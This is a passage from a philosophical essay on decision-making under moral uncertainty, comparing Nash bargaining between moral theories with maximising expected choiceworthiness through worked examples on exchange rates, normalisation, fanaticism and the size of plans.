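Jenny should plan to fund extinction work even if the weaker book persuades her, but to switch her donation to the homeless if the more powerful one does. Measured on each theory's own scale, the donation matters 19 times as much on utilitarianism as on commonsense morality, so only a large drop in her credence in utilitarianism, to below 5%, would change the decision.

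### How the policy weighs the theories after an update

The turning point follows from a general formula. Let cᵢ be a person's credence in theory i when she chooses the policy. This is the exponent in the Nash product, written here as c to distinguish it from the probabilities of evidence. Let e be a branch, meaning some evidence or argument and the situation that follows it, and let P(e | i) be the probability of e if theory i is true. Uᵢ is theory i's theory-conditional expectation for the whole policy, which weights the score in each branch by P(e | i).

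Whatever maximises the Nash product also maximises its logarithm:

c₁ log(U₁ − d₁) + c₂ log(U₂ − d₂) + … + cₙ log(Uₙ − dₙ)

Now change the policy slightly in one branch, say by adding a small chance of a different action there. Let Δᵢ be the change in theory i's score within that branch. Uᵢ then changes by P(e | i) × Δᵢ, since the theory expects to reach the branch with only that probability. Adding a small amount x to a number G raises log G by about x/G, so the whole sum changes by the total, over all theories, of

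cᵢ × P(e | i) × Δᵢ / (Uᵢ − dᵢ)

Bayes's rule says that cᵢ × P(e | i) equals P(e) × cᵢ(e), where P(e) is the person's overall probability of reaching the branch and cᵢ(e) is her updated credence in theory i once she is there. P(e) multiplies every term alike, so it can't affect which action is best. What remains is a rule for acting in branch e, which is to choose the action a with the highest total of

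cᵢ(e) × uᵢ(a) / (Uᵢ − dᵢ)

If more choices follow, uᵢ(a) includes what theory i expects from the rest of the policy.

This is MEC with updated credences. Each unit of theory i's choiceworthiness has weight 1/(Uᵢ − dᵢ), and the ratios of these weights are the exchange rates between theories. Uᵢ is theory i's expectation for the whole policy, so it is the same in every branch. The exchange rates therefore stay the same when the person learns something and updates her credences.

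In Jenny's case, the expected gain from funding extinction work is 19 under both theories in either branch, so the exchange rate is one to one. To decide on the donation, she weighs 19 times her credence in utilitarianism against her credence in commonsense morality. These are equal when her credence in utilitarianism is 5%.

The formula also changes how we should see Kira's birthday dinner. The swap she chose in March gave both of her theories a gain of 9, so her exchange rate is also one to one. After the friend's argument, she has 0.4 credence in Human Welfare, on which the pie is better by 9, and 0.6 in Animal Welfare, on which the curry is better by 1. Weighted by credence, the pie is favored by 3.6 to 0.6. She has taken the argument fully into account, but it didn't shift her credence enough to outweigh the dinner's greater importance on Human Welfare. If she had foreseen an argument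 strong enough to bring her credence in Human Welfare below 10%, her policy would have been to order curry in that branch.

Her March opinions still have some influence, because they helped determine which policy she chose, and the policy determines the rates. So she can't look up the rates in advance and use them to find the policy. She has to solve for both together by comparing whole policies, and the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of situations.

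When Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she trades off the two theories at very different rates and therefore misses a pair of choices that is better according to both. In the choice about killing, the coin toss gives utilitarianism a gain of 0.5 and commonsense morality a gain of 9.5, so one utilitarian unit counts for as much as 19 commonsense units. In the donation, the gains are reversed, and one utilitarian unit counts for only one nineteenth of a commonsense unit.

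### Whose probabilities to use

The derivation gives each theory i its own probabilities for the branches, P(e | i), and the policy needs these to respond to new moral evidence. Suppose Jenny instead used her overall probability of being persuaded, which is 50%, to score every theory. P(e) would then replace P(e | i) and drop out as a common factor, leaving theory i with the weight cᵢ / (Uᵢ − dᵢ) in every branch. That weight contains her old credence cᵢ, not one updated by Bayes's rule, so the policy would ignore the evidence. Even with the more powerful book, Jenny would plan to fund extinction work at a credence of 2% in utilitarianism.

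An example from Lloyd shows how bad this could get. A person has 50% credence in each of two theories and 100 units to spend on X, Y or Z. One theory values a unit of X at 10, of Y at 9 and of Z at −10, and the other swaps the values of X and Z. Without further information, the agents for the two theories agree to buy Y, which scores 900 on each theory. But first the person can pay an infallible oracle to tell her which theory is true, after which she will spend everything on the option that theory values most. Lloyd assumes that each agent is certain of its own theory, so each expects the oracle to confirm its theory and expects a score of 1,000 minus the fee. Both therefore agree to consult the oracle for any fee below 100 units of choiceworthiness. This is also the most she should pay according to MEC if the two theories' units count equally.

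If both agents instead used the person's overall probabilities, each would expect an even chance of 1,000 and −1,000, for an average of 0. They would then prefer the 900 they get from Y and turn the oracle down even if it were free. A rule can't be right if following it means that a morally uncertain person refuses a free and certain answer, so the agents should use the theory-conditional probabilities.

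Jenny can work out how likely an argument is to persuade her "if utilitarianism is true", even though moral theories don't usually imply predictions about books. She needs only a forecast of how her credences might change and how likely each change is. She can then use Bayes's rule to calculate the conditional probabilities, as in the earlier calculation that turned an even chance of being persuaded into 0.2 and 0.8. She does have to believe that her moral thinking is at least slightly more likely to lead her towards the truth than away from it. Otherwise, she would have no reason to update her credences at all.

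### What the derivation assumes

One assumption is that the person can choose mixed policies, which use a lottery to pick among other policies. Suppose there are only three policies, which give two equally probable theories gains of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. Without lotteries, the Nash rule selects the third policy, because the product of the two gains is zero for each of the others. But the gains of 4 and 4 imply an exchange rate of one to one, at which the third policy has a weighted total of 4 and each of the others has 5, so the derived formula disagrees with the Nash rule. They agree if she can toss a coin between the first two policies, because the Nash rule then selects the coin toss, which gives each theory an expected gain of 5, over the third policy.

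Allowing lotteries has a drawback, though. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a donor who is unsure whether to give to a charity for the poor or one for animals. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its preferred charity receives, the Nash rule ranks splitting the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it equally. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. Lloyd is less sure that the result is a problem.

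The derivation also assumes that every theory ranks gambles by their expected choiceworthiness. Otherwise Uᵢ isn't an average over branches, and the first step fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that this assumption is awkward. Lloyd thinks it is a serious limitation, because it excludes theories that give extra weight to the worst possible outcome. It may also exclude some forms of deontology, the family of views that judge acts by rules and duties. He cites Sergio Tenenbaum, who argues that such rules apply to intentional acts, and that adding risk changes what kind of act a person is performing. If Tenenbaum is right, the wrongness of taking a small risk of killing someone isn't simply a small fraction of the wrongness of killing them.

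The derivation also assumes that credences change by Bayes's rule, and people don't always change their minds that way. Suppose Jenny knows that a charismatic lecturer would bring anyone's credence in utilitarianism down to 2%, whether or not utilitarianism is true. The lecture is then equally likely to persuade her whichever theory is true, so P(e | i) is the same for both. Her policy therefore gives the theories the same weights after the lecture as before it, even though she leaves almost certain of commonsense morality. In March this looks like sensible protection against manipulation, but after the lecture it will look to Jenny as if her earlier self has overruled her on a question she now understands better. A defender of complete policies can answer that her later confidence is unjustified by her earlier standards, but she may no longer accept those standards.

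Finally, the policy must have a branch for everything that could happen. If Jenny later comes across a moral theory she had never thought of, the formula gives it no weight, because it had no credence and no delegate when she chose the policy.

### Critch's theorem

The formula for the weights doesn't depend on the Nash rule. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) gives a more general result for a different problem, in which two parties with different values and beliefs must agree on one policy for an agent that will act for both. The parties might be countries or companies sharing control of an AI system. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell 2017) presents a later version of the theorem.

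The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties share the same beliefs, any policy that can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell use the example of a cake to show that this fails when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they agree to split it, each gets 20. If they agree instead that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

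No fixed pair of weights produces the second agreement. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is below one third, Bob does. Between those values, they always split it. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, but however the tie is broken, either Alice or Bob expects at most 20.

Under the theorem, each party starts with some weight. At every later step, the agent must multiply that starting weight by the probability the party had given to what the agent has observed so far, and then choose the action with the highest weighted total of the parties' expected utilities. With equal starting weights, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 if the cake is red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

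The proof starts from the fact that the parties can mix policies by lottery, so the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. Any policy that neither party can improve on without a loss to the other therefore maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. The weights can serve as the probabilities of a hidden coin flip that selects Alice or Bob, where the selected party is right about the world and has the only utility that counts. Maximising the weighted sum is then the same as maximising expected utility for a single agent who hasn't seen the coin. The best complete policy for this agent also makes the best choice at each step given what the agent has observed, and each observation changes the agent's probabilities for the coin by Bayes's rule. These changes are the shifts in the parties' weights.

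To apply this to moral uncertainty, we replace Alice and Bob with delegates who are each certain of their own theory. Theory i starts with weight wᵢ, and in branch e its weight is wᵢ × P(e | i). If we divide wᵢ by the initial credence cᵢ and call the result kᵢ, the weight in branch e is proportional to kᵢ × cᵢ(e), where kᵢ is a fixed exchange rate and cᵢ(e) is the updated credence. So every complete policy that isn't dominated, whatever bargaining or voting produced it, follows MEC with updated credences and fixed exchange rates. The Nash rule, for example, sets kᵢ = 1/(Uᵢ − dᵢ). Conversely, a complete policy that follows MEC in this way isn't dominated, as long as every theory has a positive weight.

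Critch offers two readings of the shifting weights. On the first, the policy settles a bet between the parties, as it does with the cake. On the second, there is a fact about whose values are correct, and the agent gradually learns it. He finds the second reading a bit unnatural, since for two people with different tastes the hidden coin is only a fiction that ties together how the world works and what ought to be done. But it is the natural reading for someone who is morally uncertain, because she thinks one of her theories may be true, has a credence in each, and takes some arguments as evidence about which it is. On the first reading, Kira's delegates sound like gamblers who win influence by predicting her reactions well, whereas on the second, she is learning about ethics.

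The theorem barely constrains the exchange rates. Critch points out that a policy of maximising one party's utility and ignoring the other's also satisfies it, as does one that leaves a party worse off than if there had been no agreement. The rates may also leave ties. For example, if the donation were Jenny's only choice, the Nash rule would give rates at which the homeless and extinction work score the same, so the rates alone wouldn't require her to toss a fair coin.

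The Nash rule chooses among the possible rates and guarantees that no theory does worse than the disagreement point, but the rates then depend on where that point is. If the weaker book persuaded Jenny, she would have 20% credence in utilitarianism. With both theories' disagreement points at −10, the Nash rule implies that she should fund extinction work even then. Suppose instead that the disagreement point is what happens if she does nothing. The two people die and the money stays in the bank, which scores, say, −10 on utilitarianism and 8 on commonsense morality. Funding extinction work in both branches now gives gains of 19 and 1, so a commonsense unit counts for 19 times as much as a utilitarian one. Under the Nash rule, she should then give the money to the homeless if the book persuades her, although her credences and the scores of all her options are the same as before.

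## The case for fixed exchange rates between theories

Under the Nash rule, Jenny's exchange rates depend on the disagreement point and on which choices she considers together. Under MEC, she needs the rates before she can compare any options. If she then keeps the same rates for every choice, deciding one choice at a time leads to the same actions as picking a complete policy.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend MEC by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts. They imagine Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure what chickens experience, a factual question, or what makes something a person, a moral one. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat. So they think she should handle both kinds of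 uncertainty in the same way, and the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts is to maximise expected value.

Like the digits of π, and unlike tomorrow's weather, moral truths are not a matter of chance. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

MacAskill and colleagues allow the options in a decision to be single acts or whole plans. They treat it as a separate question whether a person should look ahead and choose the best sequence of actions. If the exchange rates between theories are fixed, she can often leave that question open.

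### Why the two ways of deciding agree

Suppose a person has 0.5 credence in each of two theories and counts their units as equal. She is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of the theories to 0.75, and she thinks either theory is equally likely to gain. If the paper supports the first theory, she will then choose between A and B. If it supports the second, she will choose between C and D. The scores come from one of Gustafsson's examples. The last column uses her credences after reading the paper.

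| Theory the paper supports | Option | First theory | Second theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| First | B | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Second | C | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Second | D | 6 | 2 | 3 |

If she decides on the day, she chooses A or C, depending on which theory the paper supports. If she decides in advance, she has four policies to compare. By Bayes's rule, the paper has a 0.75 chance of supporting whichever theory is true, so the expected values of the policies under each theory are as follows.

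| Policy | First theory | Second theory | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, or C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, or D | 5.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| B, or C | 1.75 | 5.25 | 3.5 |
| B, or D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best policy is the one she would have followed by choosing one action at a time. By the same application of Bayes's rule that gave the branch weights under the Nash rule, a policy's expected choiceworthiness is an average over the branches, with each branch evaluated using the credences she will have there. Improving the action in one branch raises this average without changing the other branches, so the best policy takes the best action in every branch.

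At a rate of one to one, Kira would therefore order the birthday pie even if she had never made a plan, so the order doesn't depend on a bargain. If she counts one Animal Welfare unit as ten Human Welfare units, she orders the curry once persuaded, because it scores 6 and the pie scores 3.6. The policy she would have chosen in March includes the same order.

The agreement holds only if the exchange rates stay constant and the person updates by Bayes's rule. If she reads a paper that supports the first theory and then starts counting each unit of the second theory double, B beats A by 4.5 to 4.25, although her policy was to choose A. Shifts like this can even produce a dominated plan. If the rates stay constant but her credence in the first theory stays at 0.5 when it should have risen to 0.75, B beats A by 4 to 3.

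She must also score policies with probabilities conditional on each theory. If she used her overall even chance instead, "B, or D" would score 4 on each theory and "A, or C" only 3. Gustafsson takes this as a reason to reject scoring policies with overall probabilities, because MEC would fail by that method even if everyone agreed on the exchange rates.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state that modelling each choice alone also requires the choices to be separable under every theory. For example, a donor might pay for one well this year and another next year, choosing between the same two villages each time. Under a theory that values equality between the villages, the outcome might score 10 if each gets a well and 0 if one gets both. Neither choice matters under that theory when considered alone. The donor can still decide year by year, but only if she looks ahead when making the first choice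 and remembers it when making the second.

### Where the rates could come from

When theories differ on a single point, the exchange rate between them often seems obvious. Kira's three utilitarian views, for example, share her pleasure as a unit. Philosophers call this way of finding rates a common-ground approach, but it can give conflicting rates for the same two theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with a prioritarian theory on which the value of a life is the square root of its length in years. Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years, and this gain seems equally valuable on both theories whether she is 16 or 64. If she is 16, the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If she is 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

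MacAskill and colleagues propose a universal scale of choiceworthiness, by analogy with mass. Two physical theories can disagree about how much mass an object has because both are about the same quantity. On one view in metaphysics, an object has its mass in its own right, and comparisons such as "heavier than" follow from that. Similarly, they suggest, there are degrees of choiceworthiness that don't depend on any particular moral theory, and theories disagree about which acts have which degree. If this is right, there are facts about the exchange rates between theories, and someone who uses one rate in March and another in April has used the wrong rate at least once.

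As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, choiceworthiness may instead be only a convenient way to represent how a theory ranks risky options. If so, the theory's choiceworthiness numbers don't measure a quantity that another theory could also describe.

Stefan Riedener derives exchange rates from a person's own judgements, using a variation on a theorem of Harsanyi's. As Gustafsson describes it, the person judges which options are better overall, given her uncertainty. Suppose her judgements satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and she always prefers an option that is better on some theory and at least as good on all the others. Her judgements can then be represented as expected values in only one way, and this representation gives her exchange rates. For example, if she has 10% credence in one theory and 90% in another, and still judges that she should follow the first,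 the difference at stake on the first must count for at least nine times as much as the difference on the second.

MacAskill and colleagues think this reverses the order of explanation. Their example is Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give much of it to the very poor. It seems that she should donate, but that is because we already think more is at stake if Singer is right. Gustafsson objects that many different sets of judgements satisfy the axioms, each with its own exchange rates, and that choosing among them looks arbitrary. The axioms he lists also don't require keeping the same set of judgements from one month to the next, which the agreement between policies and separate choices depends on.

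### Normalisation and the size of the decision

Another way to get exchange rates is normalisation, which rescales each theory by the spread of its scores. Lockhart proposed equalising the range, the gap between a theory's highest and lowest scores. When theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. They want equally probable theories to have equal influence. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence, so they measure influence by distance from such a theory. That distance depends on the standard deviation of the theory's scores, the square root of the variance.

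They argue against equalising ranges by comparing an absolutist theory with a form of utilitarianism. On the absolutist theory, lying is always wrong, and almost everything is either permissible or about equally wrong. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible outcome is saving ten billion lives and the worst is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. If we equalise the ranges over all possible options, telling a lie counts as much as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. A person with 1% credence in the absolutist theory then mustn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Equalising variances instead gives the absolutist theory less weight, because so many of its scores lie at the two extremes.

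Both methods measure spread over a set of options, and narrow normalisation uses only the options at hand. For Kira's office lunch, the difference between pies and curry is 1 on Human Welfare and 9 on Animal Welfare. Normalisation makes these differences equal, so one Human Welfare unit counts for nine Animal Welfare units. At her birthday dinner the differences are 9 and 1, so one Human Welfare unit counts for a ninth of an Animal Welfare unit. With two options, range and variance both give this result, and the theory with more credence decides each choice. Kira gets the same dominated plan as when she held separate votes.

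Narrow exchange rates can also shift because of an option nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, who awards grants and is unsure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans do.

| Project | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
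| Migraine research by injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal and he equalises the ranges. Without the rat research, both ranges are 10, and eradicating the disease wins with a total of 24, against 20 each for cash and the leaflets. Adding the rat research widens the first theory's range to 70, so each of its units counts for a seventh as much. Cash then beats eradication by about 11.4 to 11.1. Abdullah can avoid this by leaving out options that are worse than some alternative on every theory, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest. That doesn't help Kira, because each of her two dishes is best on one theory.

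MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour narrow normalisation for theories that can't otherwise be compared, partly because people can roughly estimate the spread among the options in front of them. This rule doesn't keep the exchange rates between those theories constant, so the agreement between choosing one action at a time and choosing a complete policy covers only theories that share a scale.

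Kira could normalise once, over all the plans open to her in March. Each theory's expected score for a plan then runs from 0 to 10, the exchange rate is one to one, and she chooses the swap. But if she had first thought about the problem in April, the ranges would have been 9 and 1, and she would have ordered curry once persuaded. So what she should eat in April again depends on a lunch menu that is no longer available. Gustafsson rejects this version because it violates decision-tree separability. Kira must also decide how much of her life to treat as one decision before she can calculate the rates, although fixed rates were supposed to make that choice unimportant.

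Broad normalisation calculates each theory's spread of value over all possible options, which would give her one exchange rate for life. Using the range as the spread fails for theories with no best or worst possible option, such as total utilitarianism, because it is always possible to add another happy person. Using the variance can work for many such theories, but it requires a measure, which is a rule for how much each possible option counts in the average.

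An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows why the measure matters. Suppose the only possible options are A, B, C and D, which score 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another. The variance of the scores is 54 on both theories. Now divide D into two options that differ in no morally relevant way, such as flicking a switch left or right. The variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and each unit of the second theory loses about 5% of its weight relative to the first. For someone with 39% credence in the first theory, this changes the best option from D to A. A measure prevents this by dividing D's share between the two new options.

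It is hard to say where the measure should come from. Gustafsson argues that if it reflects how likely the person now thinks she is to face or choose each option, the method amounts to narrow normalisation again. In a related paper, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest using her fundamental prior probabilities, the ones she would have before any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on priors she had in the past, and agrees with a review by Marcus Pivato that the measure is ad hoc.

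A constant rate can also be the wrong one. Suppose the only possible worlds are an empty one, one with 100 humans, and one with 100 humans and 800 animals. Humans-only utilitarianism scores them 0, 100 and 100. A version that counts each animal as half a human scores them 0, 100 and 500. If we rescale the second theory to have the same range as the first, its scores become 0, 20 and 100. Someone who comes to believe that animals matter would then have to treat humans as worth a fifth of what she previously thought. MacAskill and colleagues use this example to argue that we can't work out how theories compare from the range of their scores alone.

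### Amplified theories

If there is a universal scale, two theories can imply the same choice in every case and still differ in how much is at stake. One theory is an amplified copy of another if it multiplies every difference in choiceworthiness by the same number greater than 1. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Ursula, who used to think that wrongful acts were ten times as bad as wrongful omissions and now thinks they are equally bad. She may feel horror at having let people die if she concluded that omissions are worse than she thought, or blame killers less if she concluded that acts are less bad than she thought. These two new views rank her options identically, but the first is an amplified copy of the second.

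Gustafsson grants the universal scale for the sake of argument and says that it only moves the arbitrariness from the exchange rate to the division of credence among the amplified copies. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't support any particular amplification, so a person can't use them to decide how to divide her credence, and that division can determine what she should do. Suppose she has 20% credence in utilitarianism, divided between an ordinary version and a copy amplified ten times. If she divides it equally, utilitarianism has a total weight of 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.1. If she gives the amplified copy only a tenth of that credence, the weight is 0.18 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.38. Choosing between these divisions has the same effect as choosing between exchange rates of 5.5 and 1.9.

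MacAskill and colleagues had argued earlier that we have some sense of which amplifications are plausible. Hardly anyone would take seriously a prioritarian theory on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth under utilitarianism. People would give far more credence to a version on which the year is worth about the same. This rules out wild rates, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1.9 and 5.5. Averaging the amplifications by credence may not even produce a finite rate. If a person gives half her credence in a theory to a copy amplified 2 times, a quarter to one amplified 4 times, an eighth to one amplified 8 times, and so on, every copy adds 1 to the average amplification, so the average is infinite.

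Gustafsson nevertheless concedes that, even if the exchange rates are arbitrary, a person who follows MEC and keeps them constant never follows a dominated plan and doesn't need to consider options that are no longer open. He concludes that MEC might still be the best approach to moral uncertainty, unless rationality requires people to be certain about morality.

If Kira's rates are arbitrary, though, she could ask in April why she should keep the ones she picked in March, much as Gustafsson asks why a resolute person should keep an early plan. If there is a universal scale, she should keep them because they are still her best estimate of a fact. Otherwise, keeping them is a commitment, a little like keeping a plan. It is less demanding than resolute choice, since she still updates her credences in response to every new argument, but the consistency over time that MEC is meant to provide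 depends on it.

### Fanaticism

Critics of MEC object that improbable theories with enormous stakes can determine what a person does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She has read that about 10 billion billion insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human being. She decides to spend nearly all her time and money on relieving their suffering, though she is almost certain that this is worthless.

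In a more purely moral case, someone is unsure whether to count only people who already exist or everyone who ever will. MacAskill and colleagues, who present the case, put the number of people alive at 7 billion and the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more. Suppose an act takes one unit of wellbeing from everyone alive and gives one unit to each of 10 trillion future people. Under MEC, a credence of 0.1% in the theory that counts everyone is enough to make the act the better choice.

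They answer that stakes are supposed to work this way. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that unlikely hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Nobody would conclude that destroying the planet must therefore be less bad than it seemed. They agree that chasing a tiny chance of an enormous payoff is worrying, but they see this as a problem for decision theory in general. Heiyau's case supports them, since her doubts about insects are at least partly doubts about facts.

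The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument that some fanaticism is correct. One option gives a benefit to one person, picked at random from a very large group. The other is a gamble that will probably help nobody but might give everyone in the group a slightly larger benefit. If each person's chance of benefiting is the same either way, the gamble is better for each of them. Yet choosing it is fanatical, because it gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

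The usual ways of avoiding fanaticism can also bring back the dilemma about policies. One is to ignore very small probabilities. Suppose Kira ignores any theory in which she has less than 1% credence. She has 0.8% credence in a demanding theory, and there is a 10% chance that an argument will raise this to 8%. If she chooses a complete policy using today's credences, she ignores the theory even when planning for the case where her credence rises. If she waits and her credence does rise, she takes the theory into account.

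The other way is to put an upper limit on choiceworthiness. Saving a life then counts for less if she has already saved many others, so the theory no longer treats her choices as separable, and she can't model each one on its own. She also becomes extremely cautious near the limit. For some number of lives, she would prefer a given chance of saving that many to a 1% smaller chance of saving any larger number.

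Accepting fanaticism can itself lead to sure losses. If choiceworthiness has no limit, some gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes are worth more than any outcome they could produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that a person who values gambles this way sometimes makes a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another she could have made, and gives up something of value to avoid information. The two-branch example avoids this problem because it has only finitely many outcomes.

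The Nash rule is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism. It needs no exchange rates, so amplifying a theory gives that theory no extra influence. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the rule can still follow a theory with 1% credence if the disagreement point is so bad for the theory with 99% that its bargaining position is weak. They aren't sure that fanaticism is objectionable, or that any reasonable rule avoids it, but they think it is the most plausible reason to resist their conclusion that MEC is better than bargaining.

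## The case for plans of limited size

Anyone who rejects MEC, whether because it leads to fanaticism or because she doubts that moral theories share a scale, still has to decide how many choices a bargain between her theories should cover. A bargain over a single choice leaves nothing to trade, and no one can work out a plan for a whole life. A natural compromise is a plan that covers several choices, but it is hard to say which choices belong in it and why.

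### Small-world consistency

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone can justify a particular plan size. There are many ways to divide a life into decisions, and none is privileged. A usable rule should therefore give much the same verdicts under a wide range of divisions, a requirement they call small-world consistency.

Nash bargaining doesn't meet it, as Jenny's case showed. Without exchange rates, we can say that a choice matters a lot on some theory only by comparing it with other choices on the same theory, and a model of one choice leaves the others out.

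In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt gave this problem as one of two main reasons for ranking bargaining below MEC. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than a version of MEC that normalises the theories. The problem of small worlds can't settle that question, because MEC with normalised theories has the same problem, as Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Kira ran into it when she rescaled her theories at each meal. Only someone who uses fixed exchange rates between theories can avoid having to specify the size of the decision.

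### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a version of bargaining that they call Moral Marketplace Theory. As in Lloyd's property rights approach, each theory has a representative, who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is what happens if each representative spends their share alone. If they can all do better by signing a contract, the Nash rule selects its terms. The credences already determine the shares, so they are not used again as exponents in the Nash product.

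In one example, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create people. She can give her savings to a fertility charity, a contraception charity or a charity that supplies malaria nets. Utilitarianism scores these options 10, −10 and 3, and anti-natalism scores them −10, 10 and 3. If each theory's representative spends half the money separately, the two gifts cancel out and the total score is 0 on both theories. If the representatives agree to give everything to malaria nets, the score is 3 on both, and no other division of the money gives a higher product of the two scores.

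When a person can't divide her options, the representatives own lottery tickets instead. Each representative's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in that representative's theory, and they can make contracts before the draw. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to trade, so there is a 10% chance that she pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they offer a second version, in which she takes whichever option has the highest chance of being chosen in the lottery.

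If Jenny considers her two choices separately, each ends in a tie, and the second version permits either option. She may therefore choose any of the four combinations. One of them is killing one person and funding the homeless, which is worse on both theories than letting two die and funding extinction work.

Even proportional giving depends on the size of the decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend that a donor split her money in proportion to her credences, but they assume that the donation has high stakes on both theories compared with anything else she expects to decide. If her career mattered far more on one theory, that theory's representative would offer part of the theory's share of the donation in return for influence over her career.

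### Decisionism

They answer the charge of arbitrariness with decisionism, the view that a person's options at any moment are the plans she can decide on then. They argue that people use a theory of moral uncertainty to decide what to do, so it should select from the things they could decide. Nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, unless she knows that she is about to die. But nearly anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four combinations. Her theories should therefore bargain over all four, which leads her to let the two die and fund extinction work.

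Jenny can also decide about the killing and leave the donation for later. The verdict stays the same if she puts these smaller plans on the same list and scores them by what is likely to follow. Letting the two die and later tossing a coin over the donation would be worse by utilitarian standards than the lottery with no contract, so utilitarianism's representative would reject this plan. The representative would accept a plan that also funds extinction work. Decisionism therefore needs only an upper limit on the size of plans, and a person's abilities supply one. This seems a fair reply to the claim that any limit is arbitrary.

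Kaczmarek and colleagues credit the idea to Hedden, who drew a nearly opposite conclusion from it, that a series of actions spread over years is not an option unless the person can bind her later self. If Jenny won't make the donation until next year, the value of a decision about it today depends only on what it will lead her to do. If she is going to bargain again next year, it will lead her to toss a coin. Decisionism therefore gives the intended verdict only for plans that Jenny can expect to carry out.

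Other accounts limit a person's options differently. *What Are Our Options?* argues that the best option depends on how broadly we describe a person's options, and limits them to actions, or sets of actions, that she can secure at the time. On an account like this, Kira has the option to swap in March only if something she can do in March would get her to order the pie in April. For Mullen (2018), a person's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. Two equally capable people could then have different options because one of them doubts herself.

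### Common sense and career plans

Newberry and Ord advise convening the parliament where common sense suggests, and they don't appeal to abilities to support this. They admit that in practice this is much the same as setting the question of scale aside, as most writers on moral uncertainty do when they take the list of options as given.

Common sense probably gives the wrong answer in Jenny's case. Few people would think to combine a decision about killing with one about charity, so the two motions would go to separate sittings. The common-sense rule works better for choices that people already plan together.

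*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) describes such a case. A student has 40% credence in a theory that prioritizes reducing risks to human survival and 60% in one that prioritizes alleviating poverty. She has to choose a career and decide where to donate. Her time and money are worth five times as much in AI safety as in poverty work on the survival theory, but twice as much in poverty work on the poverty theory. If she settled the two questions separately, she would split her donations 40 to 60 and try to split her career the same way, and she would probably not get far in either field. If she considered them together, she might choose a career in one field and give most of her donations to the other.

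Plant gives no totals, but suppose her career and her donations each amount to 100 units of resources, and splitting the career halves what it achieves.

| Plan | Survival theory | Poverty theory |
|---|---|---|
| Split both the career and the donations 40 to 60 | 390 | 240 |
| Work on poverty, give 80% of donations to AI safety | 520 | 320 |

The second plan is better on both theories. The poverty representative owns 120 of the 200 units. She uses 100 for the whole career and the other 20 for part of the donations, so nobody has to split the career.

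Plant accepts that the grandest model is the right one in principle. He takes the difficulty of using it as a reminder that decisions are complicated, not as an objection to bargaining. Planning a life is hard even for someone certain about morality, but that doesn't mean she should adopt simplistic rules. This answers the complaint about difficulty well, but it doesn't answer the demand for small-world consistency. Jenny can't plan her two choices separately without loss, even though neither affects the other, while someone certain of utilitarianism can do so with unrelated choices.

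### Better and worse planners

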